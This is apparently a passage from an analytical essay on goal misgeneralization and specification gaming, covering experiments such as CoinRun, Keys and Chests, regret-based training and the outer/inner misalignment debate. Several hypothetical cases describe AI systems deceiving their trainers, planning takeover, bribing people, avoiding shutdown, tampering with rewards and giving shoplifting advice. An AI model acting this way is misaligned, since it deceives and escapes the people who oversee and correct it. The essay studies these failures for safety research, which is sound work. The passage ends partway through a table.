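The researchers had told this model its goal, so the study does not show that training gives models goals of their own. But it suggests a way to test the CoinRun agent. Researchers could look for an internal representation of the place the agent is heading for, change it, and see whether the agent goes somewhere else. If the agent found a sensible route to the new place, that would be much better evidence of a goal than more runs in which it goes right.

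### A goal or a habit

The result with the permeable wall makes the CoinRun agent look less goal-directed than the main result does. If the agent's goal were to reach the end of the level, it should have stopped there. "Move right" fits its behavior better, but this goal has no destination, and we would expect the same behavior from a habit.

There are good reasons to expect the agent to have a habit of moving right rather than a goal. Every training level led from left to right, so moving right was nearly always rewarded, and the network had to choose each action from a single image. But Hilton and colleagues' agent also dodged moving enemies, timed its jumps and failed only about one in 200 ordinary levels. A goal of getting to the right is a convenient summary of this behavior, as "it wants to win" is of AlphaGo's policy network. However, a tendency to move right, combined with a large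 set of learned reactions to obstacles, would also explain it.

A level in which a barrier forced the agent to go left before it could get further right would be more informative. An agent with the goal of getting as far right as possible would have a reason to turn back, while one with only a habit of moving right would keep running into the barrier. Finding the detour would be good evidence of a goal if the agent had not practised similar ones in training. Failure would be weaker evidence against one because, as Arghal and colleagues warn, the agent might have the goal but lack the ability to find the way.

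Whether the CoinRun agent has a goal or only a habit matters for some premises of the learned-goal version but not others. One premise is that a correct reward can produce an agent that competently does something its designers did not want. CoinRun supports this premise in either case. Another premise is that the agent will take new steps because they serve its goal, such as preventing people from switching it off. A habit of running right gives an agent no reason to take such steps. The CoinRun result is about as probable if training usually produces habits as it is if training usually produces goals that would lead to such steps, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

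A defender of the learned-goal version might reply that the internal mechanism is irrelevant. If a powerful system acts as though it wants to stay switched on, people will have the same trouble with it whether or not it searches through plans. This is true if the system does act that way, but we are trying to predict how future systems will act in untested situations. Describing the agent as pursuing a goal may fit its behavior on the CoinRun levels and fail elsewhere. We have more reason to trust such a description if we know that the system chooses actions for their expected results.

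Ngo and colleagues' looser definition of planning requires something close to this, and they want their account to cover policies without a separate model of the world. Nobody has shown that the CoinRun agent plans even in that looser sense.

These doubts don't support the coded-objective hypothesis, because the agent ran past the coin either way, whether from habit or in pursuit of a goal of getting further right. CoinRun is therefore stronger evidence against the coded-objective hypothesis than for a learned goal.

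## Experiments that rule out more explanations than CoinRun

In CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training, the network did not receive its reward as an input, and a habit of moving right would have worked as well as a goal. Other experiments, some also by Langosco and colleagues, each change one of these conditions and so rule out explanations that CoinRun could not.

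### The same reward with different training levels

Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of CoinRun agents with the same reward function, but varied the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. They counted how often each agent missed a randomly placed coin and ran on to the end. Separately, they counted how often it died or got stuck in levels like those it had trained on. Randomizing the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels made agents much less likely to run past the coin, and larger shares reduced this further.

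The reward function was identical in every training run, so an agent whose goal is the coded objective should not have changed. If an agent gets its goal from training instead, we would expect a change, because running right no longer scores as well as going to the coin.

The difference in score was tiny. A program that simply ran and jumped to the right collected 55.5% of displaced coins by accident in Armstrong and colleagues' test. At that rate, an agent that ignored the coin and made no other mistakes would have missed it in

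0.02 × (1 − 0.555) ≈ 0.9%

of the training levels. Losing less than 1% of the available reward was enough for training to favour a different behaviour.

A defender of the coded-objective hypothesis could say that the agent needed practice at reaching coins in unusual places. A lack of practice might explain an agent that tried to reach the coin and failed, but not one that ran past it to the wall. The result does not count against the idea that the agent seeks reward, because such an agent would have learned from the displaced coins what scored. It also fits the selection claim, since going to the coin now scored slightly better in training.

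Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm. They varied the range of positions where the coin could appear, instead of the share of levels with a randomly placed coin. An agent trained with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them anywhere. An agent that had only seen coins at the very end earned almost the same reward when the researchers made the coin invisible, so the coin seems not to have attracted it.

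Shah and colleagues' network also had a memory, which Langosco and colleagues' network lacked, so a reward-seeker could have noticed at the wall that the expected reward was missing. But in the videos they selected to illustrate the failure, the agent goes to the end of the level without the coin, and the run finishes only when time runs out. This makes it somewhat less plausible that the agent was a misinformed reward-seeker, although the network may never have learned to use its memory in this way.

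Langosco and colleagues varied a maze in a similar way. When they trained a simulated mouse with the cheese always in the upper right corner, it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and enlarged the region from size 1 to size 16. As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere. But the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, which the researchers found somewhat surprising because going to the corner no longer guaranteed the cheese. The agents may have learned to go towards the corner and then look for cheese nearby, a strategy that would have scored well in training and that combines the intended goal with the proxy.

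### A maze without a favoured direction

A second maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues helps show whether these agents had only learned to move in a certain direction. They rewarded the agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, placed at random in each maze. No direction was better than any other on average, so the agent had to find its way to something it could see. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line.

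The agent went to the yellow gem 89% of the time in 102 runs, not counting mazes where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. It occasionally got stuck in a corner. A habit like "move right" cannot explain this preference for the gem, but "go to the yellow thing" describes it well. A network could still produce this behaviour by reacting to each image without planning.

The experiment provides less evidence about the coded objective because neither test object was a yellow line. What an agent pursuing that objective would do depends on whether the code identified the reward by colour, by shape or by both. Langosco and colleagues therefore call the result goal misgeneralization only if the designers meant the agent to collect lines and not gems.

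### Proxies that training had already contradicted

Langosco and colleagues' Keys and Chests experiment partly addresses the objection that the CoinRun agent had no chance to learn the right goal. The agent moves through a maze and collects keys, each of which can open one chest. It earns reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests.

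In the test, the agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless and collecting them delayed the reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the run trying to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed the keys it was carrying, while there were still chests to open.

Picking up a key never earned reward by itself in training, which contradicted the idea that keys scored. A reward-seeker that understood the rules would have stopped collecting keys once it had enough for the chests, but a cruder one might have continued. Chests were plentiful in training, so each extra key usually let the agent open another chest, and an agent that still valued keys at that rate would have kept collecting them. It is harder to explain this way why the agent went after the pictures of keys, because they had never led to a chest.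 That behavior looks more like an attraction to anything that resembles a key, though the agent may have mistaken the pictures for keys it could reach.

In Shah and colleagues' Monster Gridworld, an agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Training also included evidence against this proxy, because shields never earned any reward. The researchers trained agents in episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them for 200 steps.

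Monsters were almost always present in the 25-step runs. In the test, the agent trained on those runs collected more shields and fewer apples than the agent trained on 200-step runs. The agent trained on 100-step runs had experienced periods without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agent. Once the monsters were gone, these two agents picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random.

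The reward function was the same in all three cases, so this is further evidence against a coded-objective agent, provided that such an agent would know it no longer needed shields. But the failure was only partial. Shah and colleagues place the 25-step agent's goal between the intended one and an unconditional preference for shields. A reward-seeker that expected more monsters might also have collected shields as insurance. That expectation would have been reasonable in 25-step runs, and the agent had little experience of a world without monsters.

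In both experiments, the researchers chose a test that would expose the proxy. Shah and colleagues' Tree Gridworld had no separate test. The agent earned a point for each tree it cut down, and trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. While the agent was bad at cutting trees, getting faster always earned it more points. It became good enough to cut down almost the whole forest, and then earned close to nothing for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. In other runs, where trees could not grow back once they were all gone, it never recovered.

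The agent's own growing skill caused the distribution shift here, rather than an experimenter moving a coin or changing the number of keys. An agent pursuing the coded objective would have spared some trees if it cared about future points and understood how trees grow. But this agent was still learning when it failed, so the result might show only that it did not yet understand regrowth.

### An agent that could see its reward

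The most direct evidence against the misinformed reward-seeker explanation comes from an agent that received its reward as an input. Another research group had built the agent to study cultural transmission, in which one agent learns from another's behaviour. Shah and colleagues learned of the failure from one of the agent's builders, and they describe it as found in the wild because nobody had designed the experiment to produce it.

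The agent moves through a simulated three-dimensional world, 32 metres on each side, with obstacles and five coloured spheres. It has to visit the spheres in an order that changes at random between runs. It receives a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative reward for visiting a wrong one. Its observations include its past reward.

Training sometimes included a partner bot that visited the spheres in the correct order and might disappear partway through. Following the partner was an easier way to learn the order than trial and error. The agent earned reward only for its own visits to spheres, never for staying close to the partner. A separate part of the training taught it to predict the partner's position, which may have made the network more sensitive to the partner.

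For the test, Shah and colleagues kept the partner in the world for the whole run and used three kinds of partner: an expert, a bot that moved at random, and an anti-expert, which always went to a wrong next sphere. With the expert, the agent did about as well as the expert itself. With the anti-expert, it followed skilfully past the obstacles and received one penalty after another. Its average score over 100 runs was well below zero, far worse than the total of 0 or 1 that doing nothing or acting at random would usually have earned.

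The CoinRun agent never received any evidence against a belief that reward lay to the right. This agent received such evidence whenever it went to a wrong sphere. Suppose that a reward-seeker starts out 99.9% sure that its partner knows the order. Suppose also that following a good partner leads to a penalty at 5% of spheres, because the agent sometimes blunders, and that following an anti-expert leads to one at 95%. Each penalty then multiplies the odds that the partner is unreliable by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. The odds start at 1 to 999, and after three penalties they are

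19³ / 999 ≈ 6.9,

which means a probability of about 87% that the partner is unreliable. These figures are invented, but they show that even a very confident reward-seeker should change its mind quickly if it understands the penalties. Shah and colleagues would have wanted the agent to do this. It could reasonably follow the anti-expert at first, but after a penalty it should have explored to find the right order.

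An agent whose goal was the coded objective, the score, would also have stopped following its partner. This agent kept following, as we would expect if it had learned to follow its partner.

### Whether the agent could use the reward signal

The network may have received the reward as an input but never learned to use it, because copying the expert would have earned a good score anyway. If the agent could not interpret the penalties, it could not use them as evidence, and the calculation above would not apply.

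Shah and colleagues provide only partial evidence on this point. When the expert disappeared during training, the agent kept visiting the spheres in the correct order from memory. It could therefore do the task alone, but only after a partner had demonstrated the order. This required memory but not the reward input. To find the order without a demonstration, the agent would have had to try a sphere, notice a penalty and try another.

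Training gave the agent some incentive to learn this, because a partner was not always present. Shah and colleagues say it would be straightforward "in principle" for the agent to realize from its rewards that it was visiting the wrong places, but they do not show that it could. They list its capabilities as moving through the environment and imitating another agent.

The gap matters for the researchers' classification because their definition of goal misgeneralization requires the agent to have the capabilities needed for the intended goal. If the agent could not work out an order from rewards even after a little further training, part of the failure would be a lack of capability. But it would not be a general breakdown, because the agent still found its way around with the anti-expert. When the researchers turned its view upside down, by contrast, it got stuck near the top of the map and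 did nothing coherent.

The objection does less to defend the reward-seeking hypothesis. Under Højmark and colleagues' definition, a reward-seeker's beliefs about its grader must guide its behaviour. An agent that received its reward as an input throughout training and learned to ignore it is therefore unlikely to be a reward-seeker. One could still count it as a reward-seeker by assuming, without independent support, that it wanted reward, trusted its partner and could not interpret the signal. Such an agent would behave exactly like one that had learned to follow.

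Researchers could run the agent without an expert from the start and see whether it avoids spheres that have just earned a penalty. They could also pair it with an expert and reverse the sign of the reward it observes. If its behaviour stayed the same, it was probably not using the reward signal. Until someone runs these tests, the experiment is good evidence that the agent was not seeking reward, but weaker evidence that it could have pursued the intended goal but pursued another.

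The agent's builders suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it learns to follow only the useful ones. Like moving the coins in CoinRun, this would change the agent's experience but not its reward function.

Shah and colleagues also gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it asked for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluated an expression. When they gave it an expression with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The task had no reward, so a mistaken belief about reward is not a natural explanation. But Gopher may have copied the pattern of its ten examples, so this is weak evidence for a goal.

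### Choosing training levels by regret

Moving the coin in 2% of training levels greatly improved behaviour in CoinRun, but other environments may need a different share. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level distinguishing if an agent could pursue the proxy perfectly there and still do badly at the intended goal. They studied how rare distinguishing levels can be before an agent learns the proxy, and whether a training method can find these levels by itself.

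Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. A policy that always pursues the proxy does as well as possible in the other levels and loses at most 1 point in each distinguishing one, so its average training score is at most α below the best possible. Training rarely finds the best policy. If it can stop at any policy within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it may stop at the one that pursues the proxy.

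That policy could lose very little in training and much more later. If 1% of the training levels are distinguishing, the policy loses at most 0.01 on average. If every later level is distinguishing and the policy loses 0.9 on each, its average loss is 0.9. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible but not how likely it is, because Abdel Sadek and colleagues do not model which policies training tends to find.

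Their remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the difference between the best possible score in a level and the agent's score there. For a policy π and a level θ,

G(π, θ) = max_π′ V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the expected score. Ordinary training looks for a high average score over a fixed mixture of levels. Minimax regret instead looks for the policy whose largest regret in any level is as small as possible. If the agent can see the whole level, some policy is best everywhere and has no regret. A policy within ε of that ideal loses at most ε in any level, however rare the level was in the original mixture.

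In practice, an adversary has to find the levels where the agent does worst. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared three ways of choosing levels:

- Domain randomization draws new levels from the fixed mixture.
- Prioritized level replay keeps a store of levels with high estimated regret and trains the agent on those.
- ACCEL does the same but also makes small random edits to stored levels, such as adding a wall.

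They estimated regret in two ways. One compares the agent's current score in a level with the best score it has ever achieved there. The other calculates the best possible score exactly, which is feasible in small mazes but not in most real tasks.

They tested the methods in three mazes based on Langosco and colleagues' experiments. The table's last column gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels that domain randomization needed before the agent behaved as intended.

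| Maze | Intended goal | Proxy | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys | 10% |

Two of the maze environments needed a much higher share of training levels that separated the goal from the proxy than the 2% that had sufficed in CoinRun. At 1%, the agent in Cheese in the Corner still learned the proxy. It trained on 256 mazes in each of about 6,100 rounds, so roughly 15,000 mazes had the cheese away from the corner and gave it an opportunity to learn the difference. A reward-seeker that firmly believed reaching the corner brought reward would have had to keep that belief through thousands of mazes that contradicted it. But the network did not store those mazes individually, and they may have changed its parameters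 too little to correct the belief.

All the regret-based methods produced the intended behaviour in Cheese in the Corner when 1% of training levels were distinguishing. ACCEL with exactly calculated regret did so in all three mazes even when only one training level in 100,000 was distinguishing. The methods succeeded by training more often on the rare levels. They failed when no training level was distinguishing, unless ACCEL could create such levels through its edits, for instance by moving the cheese.

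Estimated regret was less reliable. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. The distinguishing levels had ten keys and three chests, so the agent rarely got a high score by luck. Its best past score was therefore well below the maximum, and the adversary's estimate of regret was too low in those levels.

Longer training only partly closed the gap between domain randomization and the regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1% distinguishing levels, domain randomization gradually stopped producing the proxy after 200 million steps. With a smaller share of distinguishing levels, even 1.5 billion steps of domain randomization did not match the performance that most regret-based methods had reached in 200 million.

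Abdel Sadek and colleagues also revisited the growing region around the corner, restricting the cheese in the distinguishing levels to squares of different sizes and then testing agents with the cheese anywhere. Agents trained with domain randomization scored poorly at every size, while those trained with regret-based methods sometimes learned to find the cheese.

The reward function was the same for every method and every share of distinguishing levels. These results therefore support the same argument as the displaced coins, on a larger scale. If the agents had the reward function as their goal, how often they saw each kind of level in training should have mattered much less.

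### Checking for a wrong goal instead of incompetence

A low score in the distinguishing mazes could also mean that the agent couldn't find its way. To check for this, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested each agent in non-distinguishing levels, where the proxy and the intended goal favour the same behaviour. All the agents scored well there except one in Keys and Chests that had never trained on such levels. They also scored the agents in distinguishing levels as though the proxy had been the goal, although they had never rewarded the proxy in training.

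For the two cheese mazes, they scored the proxy by giving a point for reaching the corner or the dish. The proxy in Keys and Chests was harder to score, so they measured the average number of keys the agent carried. These levels had three chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys was probably collecting too many. In general, the training conditions that led to low scores on the intended goal led to high scores on the proxy. The agents could evidently still navigate, but used that ability to pursue the proxy instead of the intended goal.

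The check can also identify incompetence. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained agents on the levels where they scored lowest, instead of those where their regret was highest. In Cheese in the Corner, the adversary mostly selected mazes in which the agent could not reach the cheese. The resulting agents did badly even in non-distinguishing levels, so their failure was not goal misgeneralization.

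This is better evidence than Langosco and colleagues had for CoinRun, but an agent with only learned reactions could still pass the check.

Cheese on a Dish, another experiment in the same paper, also tests the coded-objective hypothesis. The agent's input consists of several grids that mark the positions of different things. The researchers had marked the dish in six identical grids and the cheese in only one, to make the dish easier to learn. When they marked the dish only once, all the methods were fairly resistant to the proxy, even with few distinguishing levels. Extra copies of the dish grid made domain randomization much more likely to produce an agent that went to the dish.

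The copies added no information and changed neither the reward function nor the levels. An agent pursuing the coded objective would have had no reason to act differently when its input marked the dish more times. Under the learned-goal version, we would expect the number of copies to matter, because the goal can depend on which features are easiest for a network to learn. The number could also matter for a reward-seeker, if the copies made it more likely to believe that dishes earn reward.

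All of this work assumes that the reward function is right in the rare levels where it matters most. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that designers may make mistakes in such cases. An adversary that looks for high regret would then train the agent more thoroughly on the mistake. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) suggests, as future work, a related use of minimax regret for rewards that are only correlated with what the designers want. This would involve looking for the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over the possible strengths of that correlation.

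## When one failure can be put in either category

Langosco and colleagues called the CoinRun failure goal misgeneralization because the reward was correct and the agent competently did something else. Such a label is useful as evidence only if people would apply it the same way regardless of what they hoped the result would support. If someone can choose after the experiment whether to blame the stated objective or the learned goal, the experiment will support whichever version of the risk argument they already preferred.

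Writers on AI safety usually sort failures into outer misalignment, where the stated objective is wrong, and inner misalignment, where the learned goal differs from the stated objective. Shah and colleagues define the two using three objectives. The ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is what they use to build the system, and the revealed objective is what best describes the system's behaviour. Shah and colleagues call a gap between the ideal and design objectives outer misalignment, and equate it with specification gaming. A gap between the design and revealed objectives is inner misalignment, or goal misgeneralization.

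### The pull-request quiz

Rohin Shah, one of that paper's two lead authors, later gave more than ten full-time alignment researchers a short quiz about an AI system that writes pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code). Human programmers check each request, and if it is useful, they merge it into the program and reward the system.

- In the shorter scenario, the programmers judge every request correctly during training. Once the system is in use, it builds farms where it forces people to spend all day merging requests that add useless print statements.
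- The longer scenario adds that the system noticed it was in training. It wrote useful requests to trick the programmers, and was already planning to take over the world and build the farms.

A majority called the shorter scenario outer misalignment, and almost everyone called the longer one inner misalignment. But the longer scenario is one way the shorter one could have happened. Suppose a researcher thinks half of the cases that fit the shorter description would involve the kind of trickery in the longer one, and is sure that those cases are inner failures. That researcher can be at most 50% confident that the shorter scenario is an outer failure.

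The answers would be consistent if the researchers had thought trickery unlikely, and one person who read the quiz did reason roughly this way. Shah doubted that this reasoning explained most of the answers, because he expected researchers to find the longer scenario fairly likely given the shorter one. He suspected that people call a failure "outer" when the description focuses on the training process and "inner" when it focuses on what the system was thinking. Most serious failures involve both a training process and a system that does some thinking, so this habit can't determine which category they belong in. The sample was small, and the researchers changed their minds quickly once they discussed the question, but they were specialists using the central terms of their own field.

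### Comparing the objectives

We have to know the design objective to apply Shah and colleagues' definitions to the quiz. We could describe it as how well a request implements the feature, in a programmer's judgment, or as the probability that a programmer merges the request. Under the first description, the useless print statements would score badly, so the failure would be inner. Under the second, the system scores well because the captive programmers do merge the requests, so the failure is outer. Both descriptions give the same rewards throughout training, just as doors and red things did in the maze.

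Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* gives a similar definition as the first of three framings. This definition applies the original reward function to the system's competent but unwanted behaviour in the new situation. The failure is outer if that behaviour would earn a high reward and inner if it would earn a low one. This works when the new situation is similar to training. After a large shift, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the reward function, and Ngo thought the most worrying failures would come after large shifts.

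In a discussion of the quiz, a commenter made a more basic objection. Designers can often find out what reward they would have given, by running the reward function or asking the people who gave the feedback. But a reward that nobody gave during training had no effect on the model. Two companies could train identical systems on identical rewards, even if only one of them would have rewarded merges by captive programmers. The systems would behave identically, yet we would have to call one failure outer and the other inner. Shah agreed that this was another reason to be sceptical of comparing objectives.

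The objection is right about trained networks but does not apply to a coded-objective agent, which contains its reward function and uses it even in situations that training never included. Comparing objectives therefore makes more sense for the agents that the misspecified-objective version originally described than for the systems that developers actually train.

### Asking whether the feedback was good

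Another approach classifies a failure using only the feedback the system received. The failure is outer if the feedback on the training data was bad, and inner if that feedback was good but the system still behaved badly in new situations. Shah found this useful because developers can choose a remedy based on the label. They can correct bad feedback, or train on more varied situations if the system generalized badly.

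But the classification depends on what counts as good feedback. If good feedback means rewarding good outputs and not rewarding bad ones, both scenarios in the quiz are inner failures, because the programmers approved only useful requests. One researcher defended this reading by arguing that nobody could point to a moment in training when the system was rewarded for doing something unwanted.

Under another defensible definition, feedback is good only if it rewards good outputs that the system produced for good reasons. The longer scenario, which almost everyone had called an inner failure, then becomes an outer one, because the programmers rewarded requests that the system wrote to deceive them. The shorter scenario becomes ambiguous, because it does not mention the system's reasons.

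Human feedback also contains mistakes. If programmers wrongly approve one request in a thousand, it is unclear whether that is enough to count a later disaster as an outer failure. Shah raised this difficulty himself but did not say what error rate would be enough.

### Looking for the main cause

When the feedback was slightly wrong and the system also generalized badly, it seems natural to classify the failure by which mattered more, as Ngo suggested in a refinement of his first framing. He counts a failure as outer if incorrect training rewards were its main cause, and inner if the main cause was the network's inductive biases, its tendency to learn some patterns rather than others that fit the data equally well. He proposed measuring this by how much the designers would have had to change the rewards to prevent the failure. If correcting a few training examples would have been enough,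 the failure is clearly outer.

CoinRun comes out as inner by this measure, because the training rewards were already correct.

Other cases have several causes at once. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) divides the reasons for misaligned behaviour into incorrect training inputs and flawed cognition in the model, and warns that these "may not be clearly separable". One of its examples is an assistant that agrees with whatever the user thinks. The training input was incorrect because human raters preferred answers that matched their own views, and the cognition is flawed because part of the model infers the user's opinion, which then influences the answer. Both explanations can be true, since the raters' preferences could have produced that part of the model.

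The same document describes three contributors to the outcome its authors fear most, in which a system with an unwanted long-term goal deliberately disempowers people. Specification gaming rewards some unwanted behaviour, goal misgeneralization turns it into a long-term goal, and greater capability lets the system plan towards that goal. On this account, the disaster could not be classed as only an outer or only an inner failure, because it would result from both.

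Two papers classify the pull-request story differently. In Shah and colleagues' version, programmers compare requests, the developers train the system to write good ones, and it learns the goal of getting people to click the merge button. It eventually steals money to bribe them. The paper calls this goal misgeneralization. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, the system learns almost the same goal, getting its requests deployed, but the paper lists both incorrect inputs and flawed cognition. The main difference is that programmers in the newer story reward requests with subtle faults. Classifying the failure therefore requires the training record as well as a description of the goal the system learned.

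In Ngo's second framing, a goal is an internal representation of some feature of outcomes that correlates strongly with how good the system estimates those outcomes to be. Misaligned goals are an outer failure to the extent that different training rewards could have prevented them. A system without goals is neither aligned nor misaligned, so if the CoinRun agent has only a habit of moving right, it belongs in neither category.

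Ngo's third framing covers systems that continue to learn while in use. If further feedback could quickly have changed the system's goals, he blames the designers' choice of feedback and calls the failure an online outer one. If the goals would have withstood many corrections, he looks for another cause, perhaps rewards from earlier in training or the network's biases. He asks whether a goal counts as easy to change if changing it takes 10, 1,000 or 100,000 updates, and answers that the concept is useful without an exact boundary. That is reasonable for planning research, but a test between two hypotheses needs a boundary set beforehand.

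The boundary between outer and inner failures would also move as methods improve. Developers currently reward behaviour, but some researchers hope to reward or penalize a network's internal activity too. Ngo notes that if they succeed, more failures will count as outer, because a better reward could have prevented them. He sees this as an advantage because turning an inner failure into an outer one is a step towards fixing it.

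Writers differ on whether reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that produces its reward, fits either of the two categories. Ngo puts it in a third category, while *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* treats it as a kind of goal misgeneralization.

### An argument that CoinRun is an outer failure

The post *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* claims that a failure to generalize from training to deployment is always an outer alignment failure if training fully optimized its objective. Its definition of outer alignment covers the training situations as well as the reward function. Under this definition, training is outer-aligned only if every system that does well in training also does well in deployment.

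Suppose a system behaves badly in use. If it had the best possible score in training, the failure is an outer one, because the scoring method rated a bad system highest. If it did not, the training algorithm failed to find a better-scoring system, and the post uses "inner failure" only for problems of this sort. The post applies this argument to human evolution. It counts birth control as an outer failure because contraceptive pills did not exist in the environment where humans evolved, so wanting them did not reduce fitness there. It counts masturbation as an inner failure because masturbation was available in that environment and presumably wasted some effort.

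By this reasoning CoinRun is an outer failure, because running right earned the highest possible score when the coin was always at the end of the level. If 2% of the training levels had displaced coins, running past the coin would no longer earn the best score, and it would be a failure of optimization if the agent still did so. The agent's behaviour and the reward function would be the same in both cases, but the failure would be classified differently.

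Critics replied in the comments that the definition makes almost every problem an outer alignment problem, because no training environment includes everything a system will meet in use. Most imagined AI disasters begin when a system gains an option it did not have in training. They pointed out that the term inner alignment was coined to describe this sort of failure. Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the term, said that his own definition of outer alignment concerned only the objective function and assumed unlimited data, including data from the situations the system would meet in use.

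The post's author later added an update attributing the disagreement to definitions. The others counted generalization errors as inner failures whether or not the system contained an optimizer of its own. Restated in their terms, the argument is that a system will be aligned if its objective is right, training fully optimizes that objective, and the system generalizes without error. The participants could agree on what every system had done and would do and still disagree about the label, so no further experiment on CoinRun could have settled which label was correct.

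### InstructGPT and the labellers' instructions

The disagreement over InstructGPT was about facts as well as definitions. OpenAI trained this language model on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, the model gave detailed advice, including switching the bar codes on products.

Shah and colleagues considered the shoplifting advice a possible case of goal misgeneralization. They guessed that the training had included few harmful questions. On harmless questions, a model that always gives an informative answer would score as well as one that does so only when the answer is safe. If so, the model would have learned the wrong goal from correct feedback.

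But according to OpenAI's paper *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the company told labellers producing the training data to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, it told them to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness instead. If labellers in training would have preferred the detailed advice to a refusal, the model was doing what the feedback favoured, so the failure was specification gaming.

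Shah and colleagues asked one of the InstructGPT authors, who guessed that the rewards for informative answers to harmful questions had been noisy because some labellers preferred such answers and others didn't. Shah and colleagues therefore left the case unresolved. Asking how the labellers would have responded to a polite refusal might settle it. But here too, they may never have given that feedback, and if the labellers disagreed, the question may not have a single answer.

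The change of instructions also makes it unclear which objective OpenAI had stated. The shoplifting advice is a plain failure under the evaluation instructions, but it may be close to what OpenAI asked for in the training instructions. An outside observer who knew only the three published aims and the model's answer would probably have called the answer misgeneralization, and would have had no reason to doubt that label.

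This uncertainty affects claims about how common each failure is. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found little evidence that goal misgeneralization was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI systems. It also said that misgeneralization might explain why users can manipulate these systems into complying with harmful requests. If many of those cases count as misgeneralization, there is more evidence than the report's first statement suggests. Somebody would have to check the feedback behind each case to count them.

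### A reward for the means

Designers may also reward a step towards what they want as though it were valuable in itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) analysed this mistake in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, using an example with three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, which earns 0. Each attempt to move from there to an instrumental goal, which earns −1, succeeds only with a small probability ε. The agent can then stay at the instrumental goal or move on to the terminal goal, which earns a large reward M. After reaching the terminal goal, it returns to the common state.

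Take M = 100 and ε = 0.01. A full cycle lasts 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state, and earns 99 points. The agent's average reward is therefore

99 / 102 ≈ 0.97 per step.

Now suppose the designers mistakenly give 5 points for being at the instrumental goal and leave the other rewards alone. Under this faulty reward, completing cycles earns 105 / 102 ≈ 1.03 per step, while staying at the instrumental goal earns 5 per step. The agent that maximizes the faulty reward stays there forever, and its true average reward is −1, the worst possible. Any reward above about 0.99 for being at the instrumental goal would have had this effect, even though reaching the end goal is worth 100.

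Marklund and colleagues prove a general form of this result for their example. Let r be the true reward and V the value function, which measures how much reward a state promises for the future, relative to the average. A faulty reward r̂ conflates the two to degree β if, apart from a shift and a change of scale,

r̂ = (1 − β) r + β V, with β between 0 and 1 but not 0.

However small a minimum they set for β, the agent ends up stuck at the means if M is large enough and ε is small enough. They have proved this only for the three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever rewarding states are hard to revisit and promising but unrewarding states are easy to revisit. They also think their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real learned rewards.

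Learning a reward from people's choices can produce this error even if the choices are sensible. People often prefer a step because of where it leads, but a common algorithm assumes that they choose only by immediate reward, so it treats promising states as rewarding ones. Marklund and colleagues show that, with unlimited data, the learned reward equals V plus a constant if people compare single steps from the same starting point and the comparisons connect all the states.

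This looks like outer misalignment, because the reward function that trains the agent is wrong. But each person chose the better step. If the designers treat those choices as their stated objective, the objective was correct, and the reward model learned the wrong thing from correct feedback. The failure then resembles misgeneralization at an earlier stage of the process.

The resulting behaviour can also look as if the agent had learned to value the means under a correct reward. Marklund and colleagues discuss an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues, in which an agent was trained to play Montezuma's Revenge with a reward learned from human feedback. The agent had to use a ladder to reach a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The key-hoarding agent in Keys and Chests also kept pursuing a means past the point where it was useful, but it was never rewarded for picking up keys, whereas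 the ladder agent's learned reward had favoured climbing.

Someone who saw only the two agents' final behaviour could not tell which had received a faulty reward. Researchers can check the ladder agent's reward, because a video shows the learned reward rising as the agent climbs. They can also look at when the behaviour appeared. A faulty reward can reinforce waiting on the ladder during training. Under a correct reward, waiting would score badly whenever the agent tried it, so an excessive preference for the ladder would be more likely to survive if it led to waiting only in situations that training had left out.

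Marklund and colleagues also describe a hypothetical case in which people want an agent to shut down. If the reward gives the agent credit for steps in that direction, it may stay on to keep taking those steps. Omohundro's chess robot, by contrast, would stay on only as a means to playing chess. A report that an AI system had avoided shutdown would fit either explanation, or a third in which the system had learned staying on as a goal.

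### What a programmed reward settles

Shah thought some failures were clear cases of one category, and gave CoastRunners as an example of specification gaming and CoinRun as an example of goal misgeneralization. In simple examples like CoinRun, a program computes the reward, so people can agree on what the reward would be in situations that never came up in training. CoinRun's code would still reward only the coin after the coin had moved. In CoastRunners, the boat circled during training, so we do not need to imagine an unseen situation.

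The table applies the three ways of sorting to the main cases.

| Case | Comparing objectives | Judging the feedback | Finding the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
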